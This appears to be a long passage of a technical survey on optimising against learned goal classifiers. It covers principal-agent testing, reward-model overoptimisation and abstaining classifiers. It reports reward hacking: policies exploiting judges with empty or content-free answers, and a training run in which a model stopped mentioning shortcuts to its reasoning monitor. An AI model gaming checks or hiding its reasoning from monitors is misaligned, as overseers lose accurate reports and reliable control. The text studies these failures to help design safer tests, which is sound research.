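In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) use these theorems to argue for a limit on optimisation. They reason that nobody can write down the true goal of a general-purpose AI system, so nobody can measure the tail of the error or find in advance the point where more optimisation becomes harmful. They consider the harmful case a plausible default. Ignorance of the tail is a good reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that the tail is heavy. Their argument that a score leaves many aspects of an outcome unconstrained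 is stronger, because an optimiser can sacrifice any of those aspects for a higher score.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also supports limiting an agent's capability. In its model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises an imperfect measure causes a catastrophe unless the measure contains an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. But a less capable agent with a suitable measure can improve on present conditions.

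### Parties who choose what to submit

The optimisers considered so far lose nothing when the classifier rejects a candidate. Charging for each submission may make bad candidates not worth submitting. In *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022) consider a regulator that tests drugs and a company that knows whether its drug works. A trial costs $10 million, and an ineffective drug passes 5% of the time. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug loses $5 million on average by running a trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, it gains $40 million on average. If such companies run trials, ineffective drugs are 20 times as common as effective ones, and effective drugs pass 80% of the time, then 56% of approved drugs do not work.

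The test deters companies with ineffective drugs if the expected reward for submitting one is no more than the cost:

α × R ≤ C

Here R is the reward for approval and C is the cost of a trial. If the reward is $1 billion and a trial costs $10 million, α can be at most 1%. When the condition holds, companies have no reason to submit ineffective drugs, so nearly all approved drugs work even if most potential drugs do not. A cap on false positives alone could not achieve this in the burrito example, where most burritos were bad.

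Bates and colleagues extend the condition to rewards that vary with the strength of the evidence. A reward scheme deters companies from submitting ineffective drugs exactly when the reward divided by C is an e-value, a non-negative measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when the drug does not work. They prove that only such schemes protect a regulator who knows nothing about how common ineffective drugs are. If the regulator offers every such scheme and the profit from approval cannot exceed R, a company with an effective drug does best by choosing a Neyman-Pearson test with α equal to C/R.

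They then apply the condition to three simplified versions of the US Food and Drug Administration's approval process, assuming that the final trials cost $50 million. If a drug must succeed in two trials, a placebo passes 0.0625% of the time, and submitting a placebo is profitable only if approval is worth more than $80 billion. If one trial with a stricter standard is enough, a placebo passes 0.5% of the time and the break-even point is $10 billion. In the loosest version, which requires one success in two trials, the break-even point is about $1 billion.

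In *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026), the company can collect evidence gradually and stop whenever it likes. To deter companies with ineffective drugs, the regulator must keep their expected reward at or below the entry cost C under every stopping rule. It can do this by paying at milestones. For an ineffective drug, the chance that a suitable running measure of evidence ever reaches a level a is at most 1/a. A regulator that charges $10 million to enter could therefore pay $50 million when the evidence first reaches 10 and another $500 million when it reaches 100. The expected payment for an ineffective drug is then at most $5 million from each milestone, or $10 million in total, which equals the entry cost.

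A designer could try the same approach by charging an AI system for each submission. If the charge is a thousandth of the reward for acceptance, α must be at most 0.1% to deter bad submissions. The charge must also apply to every attempt. If the system pays once and can then try 59 bad candidates against an α of 5%, at least one passes 95% of the time. To deter the system from doing this, the designer would have to keep the reward no more than about 5% above the charge.

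A harder problem is that a goal classifier gives the same verdict on the same outcome every time. Its α is the share of failures that pass, so an optimiser that can predict the verdict can submit only those failures. In a drug trial, by contrast, the result depends partly on chance differences between patients, so any ineffective drug the company submits has about the same probability of passing. Bates and colleagues avoid this problem because the company in their model has no hidden way to influence the result.

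For an optimiser, the condition becomes Q(A) × R ≤ C. If Q(A) is 100%, the charge must be at least as large as the reward, so even good submissions make no profit. If the designer can keep the density ratio below M, capping the false-positive rate at C/(MR) is enough to meet the condition. The designer could also use a randomised test, such as a laboratory that catches every kind of bad burrito with a probability of at least 1 − α. The optimiser then couldn't raise a bad burrito's chance of passing above α.

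## Experiments in which an optimiser worked against a learned test

The bounds limit how far an optimiser can raise a classifier's false-positive rate, but only experiments show how much it rises in practice. Researchers have run many such experiments in robotics, chemistry and language modelling. Each needs a test, an optimiser rewarded for passing it, and a separate way to judge whether the results are good.

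Hardly any of the tests had a certified α. Their builders usually reported accuracy or agreement with human judges, and several tests gave a graded reward instead of accepting or rejecting. The experiments therefore can't show how a classifier with a false-positive rate certified to be at most 0.1% would have done against the same optimiser. Often they also can't show whether the false-positive rate was high before the search or rose because of it. However, they do show whether a good result on held-out data predicts a good result under optimisation.

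### Robots rewarded by a success classifier

The experiments closest to the burrito problem used examples to specify a robot's goal. In *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to distinguish states in which a simulated robot had finished its task from states that a robot reached by moving at random. They used the network's output as the reward for reinforcement learning. All the class 0 examples came from random movement, but a robot learning to earn reward soon goes to places that random movement seldom reaches.

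The independent measure was the robot's final distance from the goal, averaged over five runs. A four-legged robot that started 3 metres away finished 2.71 metres away when the task was to be at the goal at every moment, and 3.93 metres away when the task was to reach the goal at least once. A robot arm that had to push a cylinder to a target also failed. The fixed classifier worked reasonably well only in a small maze.

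Fu and colleagues' method, VICE, keeps retraining the classifier. After each round of practice, the states the robot has just visited become the new negative examples (class 0). If the robot has found a state that the classifier wrongly accepts, it goes there often, so the next classifier is trained on many negative examples of that state. With VICE, the four-legged robot finished 0.64 and 0.62 metres from the goal in the two versions of the task, and the arm's final distance fell from 0.25 to about 0.1.

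This seems to punish success, since a robot that reaches the goal supplies real successes as negative examples. VICE deals with the problem by building the robot's own behaviour into the classifier:

D = p / (p + π)

Here D is the classifier's output, p is the learned model of success, and π is the probability that the robot's current policy (its rule for choosing actions) assigns to what the robot did. When the robot behaves just like the examples, p equals π and D is one half. This is the correct output when the classifier can no longer tell the robot's behaviour from the examples, so training does not lower p.

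Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, moved the experiment to a real robot arm with camera images as input. A user supplied 80 images of success for each task. During training, the robot could also show a person an image to label as success or failure. The table gives success rates over ten trials.

| Task | Fixed classifier | Robot's own states as negatives | Human answers | Both | Questions asked |
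|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% | 25 |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50 |
| Put a book on a shelf | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% | 75 |

The person was asked about at most 0.4% of the robot's steps, so the choice of images mattered. Singh and colleagues asked about the image that the classifier rated most likely to be a success, because they found that the common rule of asking about the cases where the classifier is least certain worked poorly. Any false positives are among the states that the classifier rates highly, and the robot is trying to reach those same states.

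The zeros in the table probably overstate the damage from false positives. In simulation, a robot rewarded with the true success signal also failed in nearly every run of a door-opening task, because it almost never opened the door by chance and so had too little reward to learn from. A robot trained with a fixed classifier could fail for the same reason, even if the classifier never accepted a bad state. Success rates alone don't separate the two causes, but the improvement from adding negatives suggests that exploitation caused much of the failure.

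### Molecules and reward models

In *On Failure Modes in Molecule Generation and Optimization*, Renz and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier to predict whether a molecule would act on a chosen biological target, then had several molecule-generating programs maximise its score. As an independent measure, they trained control classifiers, one on the same data with a different random start and one on a separate half of the data. As the search went on, the molecules' scores on the optimised classifier increasingly exceeded their scores on the controls, so part of the apparent progress was specific to the quirks of one classifier.

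In *Explaining and Avoiding Failure Modes in Goal-Directed Generation of Small Molecules*, Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022) disputed this diagnosis. They traced the gap to weak predictive models rather than to the search, and with more suitable models the optimised molecules scored well on the controls too. This is encouraging, but nobody in either study made and tested the molecules, so a mistake that all the classifiers shared would not have shown up.

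Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the damage grows with the amount of search, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A reward model is a network that learns from comparisons between outputs to score what a language model writes. Asking people to judge every stage of the search would have cost too much, so a large reward model stood in for the human judge. Smaller reward models learned from its verdicts, and the optimiser worked against those. The true score rose, peaked and then fell. When the optimiser simply kept the best of n samples, the gain in true score followed the curve

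d(a − bd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back to zero at twice that distance. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, summarise the result as showing that larger reward models delay the decline but do not prevent it.

### Scoring the steps of a solution

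Researchers later hoped that a test would be harder to exploit if it checked the reasoning as well as the answer. A process reward model does this by scoring each step of a solution. Tiwari and colleagues examined three open process reward models under increasing pressure.

They began with ordinary edits to existing solutions. Rewording a solution without changing the mathematics hardly changed its score, as it should. Changing the numbers in the question so that the solution no longer fitted lowered the average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.85 on Qwen's model and 0.45 on the larger of two Skywork models. Inserting an unfounded assumption lowered it by 0.78 and 0.15 respectively. The tests were imperfect, but a developer who saw only these averages might well have thought Qwen's model usable.

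Next, Tiwari and colleagues searched for a fixed string of 100 tokens (word fragments) that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. They then used reinforcement learning to train a small language model that wrote whole solutions to problems from AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics contest, with the process reward model's score as the reward.

| Process reward model | Score of eight held-out solutions | Same solutions with the added text | Score reached by reinforcement learning | Correct answers after reinforcement learning |
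|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.31 | 0.92 | above 0.8 | at most 4% |
| Skywork, 7 billion | 0.32 | 0.38 | not tried | not tried |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 0.29 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0% |

Qwen's model withstood 1,000 rounds of the text search, but reinforcement learning obtained a perfect score from it within 100 training steps. The model scores a solution by its weakest step, and the text search only added text to flawed solutions, which left the flawed step in place. Reinforcement learning could replace the entire solution, and it converged on a single sentence that introduced a solution but contained no steps, so no step could be marked wrong. Resistance to one optimiser is therefore poor evidence of resistance to another that can produce different outputs.

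When trained against Skywork's smaller model, the policy wrote elaborate solutions that were still wrong. Tiwari and colleagues reworded the policy's solutions to new problems to find out how much of the reward came from style. The average score fell from 0.64 to 0.47. The untrained policy had scored 0.25, so about 43% of the gain from training depended on the wording.

This experiment could hardly have shown the small model losing ability, because 4% is about one of the 30 problems in a year's AIME. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic checkers, reports an experiment by Agrawal in which the policy started with a higher score. Training with a process reward model as the reward reduced the policy's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 71% to 31%.

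### Language models as judges

Most of those studies concern reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A checker compares each answer with a reference answer, or runs a program against tests, and gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The checker is the simplest kind of goal classifier. When answers are too varied for simple rules, developers often use a second language model as the judge.

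Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that one of their training runs collapsed. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and contained no solution, but the judge, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, kept accepting them. Gupta and Joshi report that 94% of outputs had become the same empty phrase.

Zhao and colleagues then gave ten content-free responses to a range of judges. On questions from many subjects, the average false-positive rate was 66% for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, 51% for the Qwen judge, 10% for GPT-4o, and below 1% for OpenAI's o1 and Claude 4. Larger models didn't always have lower rates, since a Qwen model a tenth the size of the Qwen judge had a rate of only 9%. Each figure is a value of Q(A) for an extreme Q that proposes only content-free responses, so it doesn't measure how often the judge accepts ordinary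 wrong answers.

To repair the judges, Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the opening sentence of each, labelled these fragments as failures, and added them to 160,000 existing training examples. None of the fragments matched the ten test responses. On the same questions, the retrained judges accepted at most 0.2% of the empty responses. On a harder set of questions, the smaller judge still accepted some responses about 3% of the time, and the larger judge about 5%.

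The smaller judge retrained with the fragments as extra negatives and an existing judge trained without them agreed equally well with GPT-4o's verdicts (both had a Cohen's kappa of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Yet on the harder questions the existing judge accepted some empty responses more than 11% of the time. Agreement with GPT-4o, a standard measure of a judge's quality, therefore did not show that the retrained judge was safer.

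It is uncertain how far such a repair extends, because Zhao and colleagues fixed their ten test responses in advance. Gupta and Joshi describe an automated search that tailored responses to each judge and reached false-positive rates above 90% in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and data set. They call this an upper bound because more natural responses produced lower rates. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) also warn that a policy and a judge that adapt to each other may come to share blind spots instead of removing them.

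A small repair was enough in at least one case. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, describes an agent that learned to overwhelm its judge with increasingly complicated text in search tasks. The exploitation stopped in later training runs, after the developers added a general check on style.

A better judge also helps. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two judges that marked medical and scientific answers against lists of criteria. Before training, the weaker judge agreed with a panel of stronger judges on 76–82% of verdicts, and the better one agreed on 92%. Training against the weaker judge raised reward sharply, but the panel's marks improved much less and levelled off. With the better judge the gap was smaller but did not disappear, and throughout training the panel found that answers failed some of the criteria this judge newly marked as met.

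The panel is an imperfect measure of truth. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judges make such similar mistakes that they are only about as informative as two independent ones. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) avoids this weakness by using tasks whose true reward a program can calculate exactly. Training against an over-lenient checker led to lower true reward than training on the exact reward in every replication run, and the difference was statistically significant in most of them.

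### Equal error rates, unequal results

Some tests held up under optimisation, and accuracy on held-out data does not explain which ones did. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) compared checkers for mathematics answers. The simplest checker applies handwritten rules about when two expressions are equal. More than 99% of the answers it accepted were correct, and it left a policy almost nothing to exploit. However, it rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and more when the answers came from stronger models.

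To recover some of those misses, Huang and colleagues used a small language model to recheck the rejected answers. They tested an off-the-shelf version and one they had trained for checking. On held-out data, 73% of the answers the trained version accepted were correct, compared with 68% for the off-the-shelf version, and it recovered 62% of the correct answers instead of 49%. But in reinforcement learning, the trained version's reward eventually diverged from the judgments of GPT-4o, used as an independent measure. The policy's best average score on six mathematics benchmarks was 55.6%, barely above the 55.0% achieved with rules alone. With the off-the-shelf version, the policy reached 57.3% and showed no sign of exploitation.

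All the checkers that wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict were easy to fool with meaningless text. Checkers that gave a verdict directly were much more robust, and a policy trained against one of them did not exploit it.

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of a checker's errors matters more than their rate. Errors that strike at random mostly slow learning down, and a short calculation shows why. On average, a good answer earns 1 minus the miss rate, and a bad answer earns the false-positive rate. The usual training methods compare each response with others to the same question, so only the difference between those two averages counts:

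J = 1 − (false-positive rate) − (miss rate)

In theory, learning proceeds at a speed proportional to J, stops when J is zero and goes backwards when J is negative. For the earlier classifier, with a false-positive rate of 5% and a miss rate of 36%, J is 0.59. A much stricter threshold, with a false-positive rate of 0.05% and a miss rate of 90%, lowers J to about 0.1. If errors were random, a very low α would make learning slow and provide little protection.

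Policies can tolerate a lot of random error in the checker. In an experiment by Lv, the checker gave the opposite verdict on 40% of questions, so J was only 0.2. A Qwen model still improved from 5% to 72% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 76% with a perfect checker. But a Llama model collapsed when 30% of verdicts were reversed, so the tolerance depends on the model.

Errors that a policy can learn to trigger have a different effect, which Egashira and colleagues tested by planting such errors in a checker for arithmetic problems. With a correct checker, the policy answered 85.6% of problems correctly. When the checker also accepted any response that contained a certain word, accuracy fell to 0.6%. With a different trigger, accuracy stalled at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time did no such harm, because it brought too little reward compared with an honest attempt. The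 damage depended on the extra reward from the trigger multiplied by how often the untrained policy produced it.

A classifier's false-positive rate doesn't measure how alike its errors are, which can affect how much a policy exploits them. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) demonstrates this with 64 questions and a checker that accepts exactly one wrong answer to each, so the false-positive rate is the same whether the accepted wrong answers all differ or are all alike. The more questions shared the same wrong answer, the more the policy exploited it, in three training setups and at every learning rate for which training converged. A single model that learns from every question can apply what it learns on one to all the others, and the effect disappeared when each question had its own copy of the model.

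A goal classifier for burritos could likewise accept 5% of bad burritos for 20 unrelated reasons, or because it accepts anything wrapped in gold foil and 5% of bad burritos happen to be wrapped that way. The umbrella algorithm would certify both classifiers equally, but the second is far more dangerous to optimise against because foil is easy to add to every burrito. A trained classifier also repeats its errors, so a policy that encounters one can usually learn to trigger it.

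Sometimes a policy finds such errors without becoming much less accurate. In an experiment by Zhang, incomplete tests for computer programs passed some faulty programs. This raised the training reward by about 8 points but left accuracy on new problems almost unchanged.

### Shortcuts that a model stopped mentioning

In October 2026 Google published an example in which the optimiser worked against a check on a model's reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to what the model wrote while thinking. No released model came from the run. The figures for the run are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

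During training, terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features that go with shortcuts, measured independently in the solutions, became 26% more common. A developer who read only the reasoning would have wrongly concluded that the penalty was working. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

These two percentages are the false-positive rates of a monitor that passes every solution whose reasoning mentions no shortcut. Class 0 is the solutions that take a shortcut, and the monitor wrongly passes those whose reasoning doesn't mention it. Its false-positive rate more than tripled during training. If the telltale features track the number of shortcuts, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common (1.26 × 36.4/11.2 ≈ 4.1).

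Google also examined a comparable run in which the reward process had no access to the model's thoughts. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run, but this is a single small run. A monitor that nobody trains against may keep its original error rate much longer, and leaving the reasoning out of the reward is an easy way to avoid this failure.

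### How hard the optimisers searched

The number of training steps is a poor guide to how hard an optimiser searched, and the KL divergence from the starting model gives a fairer comparison. If the optimiser keeps the highest-scoring of n samples and no scores tie, the divergence is:

log n − (n − 1)/n

Choosing the best of 27 samples gives a KL divergence of 2.3 nats from the original policy, already enough to make the KL bound uninformative at an α of 5%. Choosing the best of 1,000 gives 5.9 nats. Reinforcement learning can go much further. If a policy originally gave a particular response once in 10,000 attempts and ends up always giving it, the divergence is 9.2 nats. Best-of-n selection would need about 27,000 samples per question to reach that. The collapse that Zhao and colleagues saw was a shift of this kind, and they measured a surge in the divergence as the responses shrank.

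Even under reinforcement learning, whether a run collapses can depend on the random seed. In another experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, five of ten runs that differed only in their seeds collapsed, mostly onto empty outputs and within about 170 steps. One successful run is therefore weak evidence that a test is safe to optimise against.

Even without training, an attacker can pass a test more often by revising its failed attempts. The survey cites an attack on the tests that accompany SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real programming tasks. A single attempt produced a patch that was known to be wrong but passed the tests on 18.4% of the sampled tasks. When the attacker could revise its patch after each failure, the figure rose to 28.5%. Measuring only one attempt per task would therefore have underestimated the attacker's success rate by about a third.

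*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes searching for a checker's false positives before training begins. It notes that a policy can find them through repeated rewards, without access to the checker's code, and that a checker with no false positives on the generated cases may still have some on other cases.

A test can also become less reliable when the model producing the candidates improves, even if nobody is trying to beat the test. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker without reference answers that rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. Its false-positive rate rose from 32% to 83% because the stronger model's mistakes looked more like correct answers. Most of the policies in these training experiments had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, which is small by the standards of late 2026, so a more capable optimiser may well defeat some of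 the tests that held up.

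## Accepting only what resembles known successes

Many of these tests' false positives looked nothing like real successes. For instance, a sentence that introduces a solution and then stops has little in common with a worked proof. A designer might therefore accept only outcomes that resemble the known successes and reject all others, however high they score. Under strong assumptions, such a rule has no false positives for an optimiser to find.

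### The smallest box around the successes

Suppose a designer measures d features of each burrito, such as weight, temperature and salt content, and assumes that a burrito is good exactly when every feature lies within a certain range. The good burritos then fill a box with two faces for each feature. The designer doesn't know the ranges, but can record the lowest and highest value of each feature among the known good burritos. The designer then accepts a new burrito only if all its features fall between those values.

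The true range of each feature includes the values of all the good examples, so it also includes everything between the lowest and highest of those values. The learned box therefore lies inside the true box, and every burrito the learned box accepts is good. This holds for each burrito separately, so it does not depend on which distribution the burritos come from or how hard an optimiser searched for them.

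The same proof works for any family of concepts that is closed under intersection, meaning that the overlap of any members is also a member. The smallest member that contains the positive examples is the overlap of all the members that contain them. The true concept is one of these members, so it contains the overlap. Rules that require several properties at once form such a family. If the available properties are "odd", "prime" and "between a and b", the smallest rule that contains Yudkowsky's 3, 5, 13 and 19 is "all prime numbers between 3 and 19", which is one of his two conservative concepts. Once the designer has chosen a family, the examples determine how narrow the concept is.

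The rule does miss some successes. Let ε be the highest miss rate the designer will tolerate, and let δ now be the allowed probability that the miss rate exceeds ε. Along the inside of each of the true box's 2d faces, mark off a strip that contains a share ε/(2d) of all successes. If every strip contains at least one of the n examples, the learned box reaches into every strip. Any success it misses then lies in one of the strips, which together hold at most a share ε. The chance that all n examples avoid a particular strip is (1 − ε/(2d))^n, which is at most e^(−nε/(2d)). The chance that they avoid at least one of the 2d strips is at most 2d times as large, and this is no more than δ when:

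n ≥ (2d/ε) ln(2d/δ)

With ten features, a miss rate of 10% and a δ of 5%, the designer needs about 1,200 known successes and no examples of failure. Halving the miss rate only doubles that number. Minimum-volume sets need far more examples because they assume much less about the region's shape. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) proves that, for every family of sets closed under intersection, choosing the smallest member consistent with the examples achieves the best possible error bound, up to a constant factor.

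Some other families also allow learning without false positives. *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* (Sharma and Sun, 2025) cites Natarajan's exact condition for this. The family must have a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that its members can label in every possible way. For every set of labelled examples, the family must also contain a smallest consistent member, one that lies inside all the other consistent members.

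Unions of two intervals do not meet the second condition. Suppose burritos are good in two separate temperature ranges, and the known good ones are at 5, 10 and 60 degrees. The good temperatures could be 5 to 10 degrees plus exactly 60, or exactly 5 degrees plus 10 to 60, and neither set contains the other.

*PAC Learning with Improvements* (Attias, Blum and colleagues, 2025) shows how much damage this can do when candidates respond to the classifier. In its example, candidates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and those between 1/4 and 3/4 are good, except for a single bad point at a random position in that range. Candidates outside the range can move anywhere, and those inside it cannot move. A random sample almost surely misses the bad point, so no amount of data reveals where it is. If a classifier accepts more than half of the range, it has at least an even chance of accepting the bad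 point, and in the worst case every mobile candidate then moves there. If it accepts half or less, it rejects at least half of the good candidates who cannot move. Any learner therefore has an expected error of at least 25%, even though the bad point has probability zero under the original distribution.

Attias and colleagues also show that misses matter less when candidates can improve. Suppose people above a true skill threshold make good employees, and anyone can raise their skill by an amount r. An employer can then set the cut-off anywhere up to r above the threshold without turning away a good candidate who makes the effort. If candidates can become anything, a classifier can accept one known success and nothing else. An optimiser is such a candidate, so a goal classifier can have a high miss rate as long as the optimiser can make something it accepts. For the 10,000 scanned screwdrivers,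 the smallest concept failed only because the system could not copy any of them exactly.

### When the deciding feature is missing

The proof fails if nobody measures the feature that decides whether a burrito is good. Suppose the ten measurements do not include ricin. A burrito with a lethal dose can match a safe one on all ten, so no box or other region in those features captures the true concept. The smallest box then accepts burritos with any amount of ricin, and more good examples can only make it larger.

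If the designer does measure ricin, the rule rejects any burrito with a detectable amount, because the known good ones contain none. Adding this feature doesn't require more examples, because a single good burrito is enough to set its range at zero. A designer could therefore run a broad chemical analysis and reject any burrito containing a substance not found in the good ones. This would reject burritos with harmless new spices, and it would miss any danger the instruments cannot detect.

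Even if every relevant feature is measured, the learned box can include bad burritos when the good ones do not fill a box. For example, two preservatives might be safe separately but toxic together. An optimiser makes this worse because it may choose extreme burritos. Suppose the ten features of 1,200 successes follow independent bell curves. The learned box then extends about 3.3 standard deviations from the average in each direction. A burrito at a corner is that far out in all ten features at once, which puts it more than three times as far from the centre as a typical success. If the good burritos do fill a box, this one is as good as any other, but a designer has little reason to trust that assumption so far from typical successes.

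Wrong labels are also more dangerous here than for the umbrella algorithm, where random errors made the threshold stricter. One bad burrito labelled as good can enlarge the box, and the rule has no safety margin to compensate. If a negative example falls inside the box, we at least know that either the assumption or a label is wrong.

### Accepting only where all hypotheses agree

*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) analyses a rule that abstains unless every hypothesis that fits the data gives the same answer. "Knows what it knows" (KWIK) learners also use this rule. If the true hypothesis is in the family, it is among those that must agree, so every answer the rule gives is correct. For boxes, the inputs that every remaining hypothesis accepts are exactly those in the smallest box containing the known successes.

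No rule that is certain to avoid errors can classify more inputs than this one. If a rule classified an input on which two remaining hypotheses disagreed, it would contradict one of them, and that one could be true.

The drawback is how often the rule abstains. For a family of N hypotheses and m examples, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that, with probability 1 − δ, the share of inputs on which it abstains is at most:

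(N ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

With 100 hypotheses, 1,000 examples and a δ of 5%, the classifier abstains on at most 7.2% of inputs. A thousand hypotheses would require about ten times as many examples for a similar result. Certainty therefore takes more examples than ordinary learning, where the number needed grows only with the logarithm of N, the number of hypotheses. The limit on abstention applies only to inputs from the same distribution as the examples, so an optimiser that proposes strange outcomes may get an abstention every time.

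For some infinite families of hypotheses, the rule may never classify anything new. El-Yaniv and Wiener give an example in which the points lie along two arcs that curve towards each other, and a straight line between the arcs separates the classes. For each arc, the hypotheses agree only inside the polygon whose corners are the known examples on that arc. The polygon touches the arc only at those corners, so the rule abstains on every new point, however many examples it has. When the inputs follow a mixture of bell curves, the share of abstentions shrinks as the data grow. The rule is also easy to apply to straight-line classifiers. The designer adds the new input to the data first as a success and then as a failure, and checks each time whether a line can separate the classes. If one can in both cases, the rule abstains.

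A KWIK learner also learns from the person's answer each time it abstains. Each answer eliminates at least one hypothesis, so a learner with N hypotheses asks at most N − 1 questions, even if an optimiser chooses every input. This is a stronger guarantee than a limit on abstentions under a fixed distribution, but a learner with a million hypotheses could still ask nearly a million questions. Taylor and colleagues note that efficient KWIK methods exist only for simple families, such as small finite sets or straight-line rules with few features. A version that allows for every hypothesis being somewhat wrong may need a number of labels that grows exponentially with the number of features.

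If no hypothesis in the family is exactly right, agreement among them no longer guarantees a correct classification. In *Agnostic Selective Classification*, Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011) prove that, under certain conditions, a learner that may abstain can still match the best hypothesis in the family while abstaining less often as the data grow. Their method is hard to compute exactly, so they approximate it. The method also offers limited protection against an optimiser, because even the best hypothesis may have false positives that the optimiser could find.

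### Abstaining when an input becomes too common

A designer who cannot name a family of hypotheses that contains the true one may still know that the classifier does well on average over its training data. Let p_train(x) be the probability of an input x in training, and p_test(x) its predicted probability in use. Relying on the classifier at x incurs an unknown loss c(x), scaled so that its average over the training distribution is at most 1. Abstaining and asking a person incurs a loss k, in the same units. The designer chooses π(x), the probability of using the classifier at x.

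The expected cost of using the classifier is the sum of p_test(x)π(x)c(x) over all inputs. In the worst case, the whole cost falls on the single input where p_test(x)π(x)/p_train(x) is largest. The training average allows a cost of 1/p_train(x) at that input, so the expected cost equals the largest ratio. To keep it at or below a limit b, the designer must keep the ratio at or below b for every input. The rule that does this with the fewest abstentions is:

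π(x) = min(1, b × p_train(x)/p_test(x))

Including the cost of abstaining, the worst-case total is at most:

b + k × (average over p_test of max(0, 1 − b × p_train(x)/p_test(x)))

The designer then chooses the b that makes this total smallest. Suppose the North kitchen made 5% of the training burritos but will make all the new ones, so each of its burritos is 20 times as probable as before. With b = 5, the designer uses the classifier on a quarter of the new burritos and asks a person about the rest, so the worst-case total is 5 + 0.75k. The designer should ask a person every time if k is below 20, for a total of k, and use the classifier every time if k is above 20, for a total of at most 20.

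This is the density-ratio bound on search turned into a policy. If accepted failures make up 1% of training inputs, a limit of b = 5 keeps them to 5% of inputs in use, whatever the optimiser proposes. Abstaining imposes the upper limit that the density ratio might otherwise lack. (Quantilizers impose a similar limit on the proposals themselves.)

The rule requires an accurate prediction of what the optimiser will propose, which is hard to make. It also uses the classifier with some probability on every input that was possible in training, however unusual. If π(x) is 1% and someone submits the same bad burrito 299 times, there is a 95% chance that the classifier will be used on it at least once. A version for many inputs fixes this by replacing p_test(x) with the expected number of times that x will appear. But the calculation assumes that losses add up and that the designer's decisions do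 not affect later inputs. An optimiser violates the second assumption whenever it learns from a rejection.

If each input includes its creation time, every new input is later than all the training data, so its training probability is zero and the rule always abstains. The smallest box would reject everything for the same reason. The designer can delete the timestamps, but this requires judging that time doesn't matter, and it may matter for a burrito, which can spoil. So these rules accept too much when features are missing and too little when irrelevant ones are included.

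### Test examples chosen by an adversary

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives a way to limit errors without predicting the test distribution. The method uses the unlabelled test examples to select which ones to classify. An adversary who knows the training data, the true concept and the algorithm can replace any number of the test examples with anything.

The algorithm, called Rejectron, first picks a classifier h that fits the training data. It then looks for another classifier in the same family that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a fraction ε of the test examples. If it finds one, it abstains wherever the two disagree and repeats the search on the remaining examples. It stops when no such classifier exists.

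The true concept also fits the training data. If h were wrong on more than a fraction ε of the remaining test examples, the true concept would be a classifier of the kind the algorithm looks for, so the search could not have stopped. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the test examples, so there are at most 1/ε rounds. The algorithm never abstains on a training example, so it seldom abstains on new examples from the same source.

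With n labelled training examples, n unlabelled test examples and a family of VC dimension D, the following ε limits both the share of test examples that the algorithm gets wrong and the share of untampered examples on which it abstains, with probability 1 − δ:

ε = √(2D log₂(2n)/n) + log₂(1/δ)/n

Boxes with ten features have a VC dimension of 20. For an ε of 10% and a δ of 5%, the formula requires about 68,000 labelled examples and as many unlabelled ones, compared with 1,200 successes for the smallest box. The method needs more data partly because it also works for families that have no smallest consistent member. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some families no method can substantially improve on the square-root dependence, so halving ε takes about four times as many examples.

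The algorithm has no fixed limit on how many of the adversary's examples it may refuse to classify. Its abstention rate on a new distribution is at most its rate on the training distribution plus the total variation distance between the two distributions. If the distributions do not overlap, that distance is 1, and the algorithm may abstain on every example.

The method also requires the true concept to belong to the family and to stay the same between training and test. If the best available classifier has an error rate of 1% on both the training and test distributions, no method can guarantee that the error rate on test examples and the abstention rate on training examples both stay below about 3.5%.

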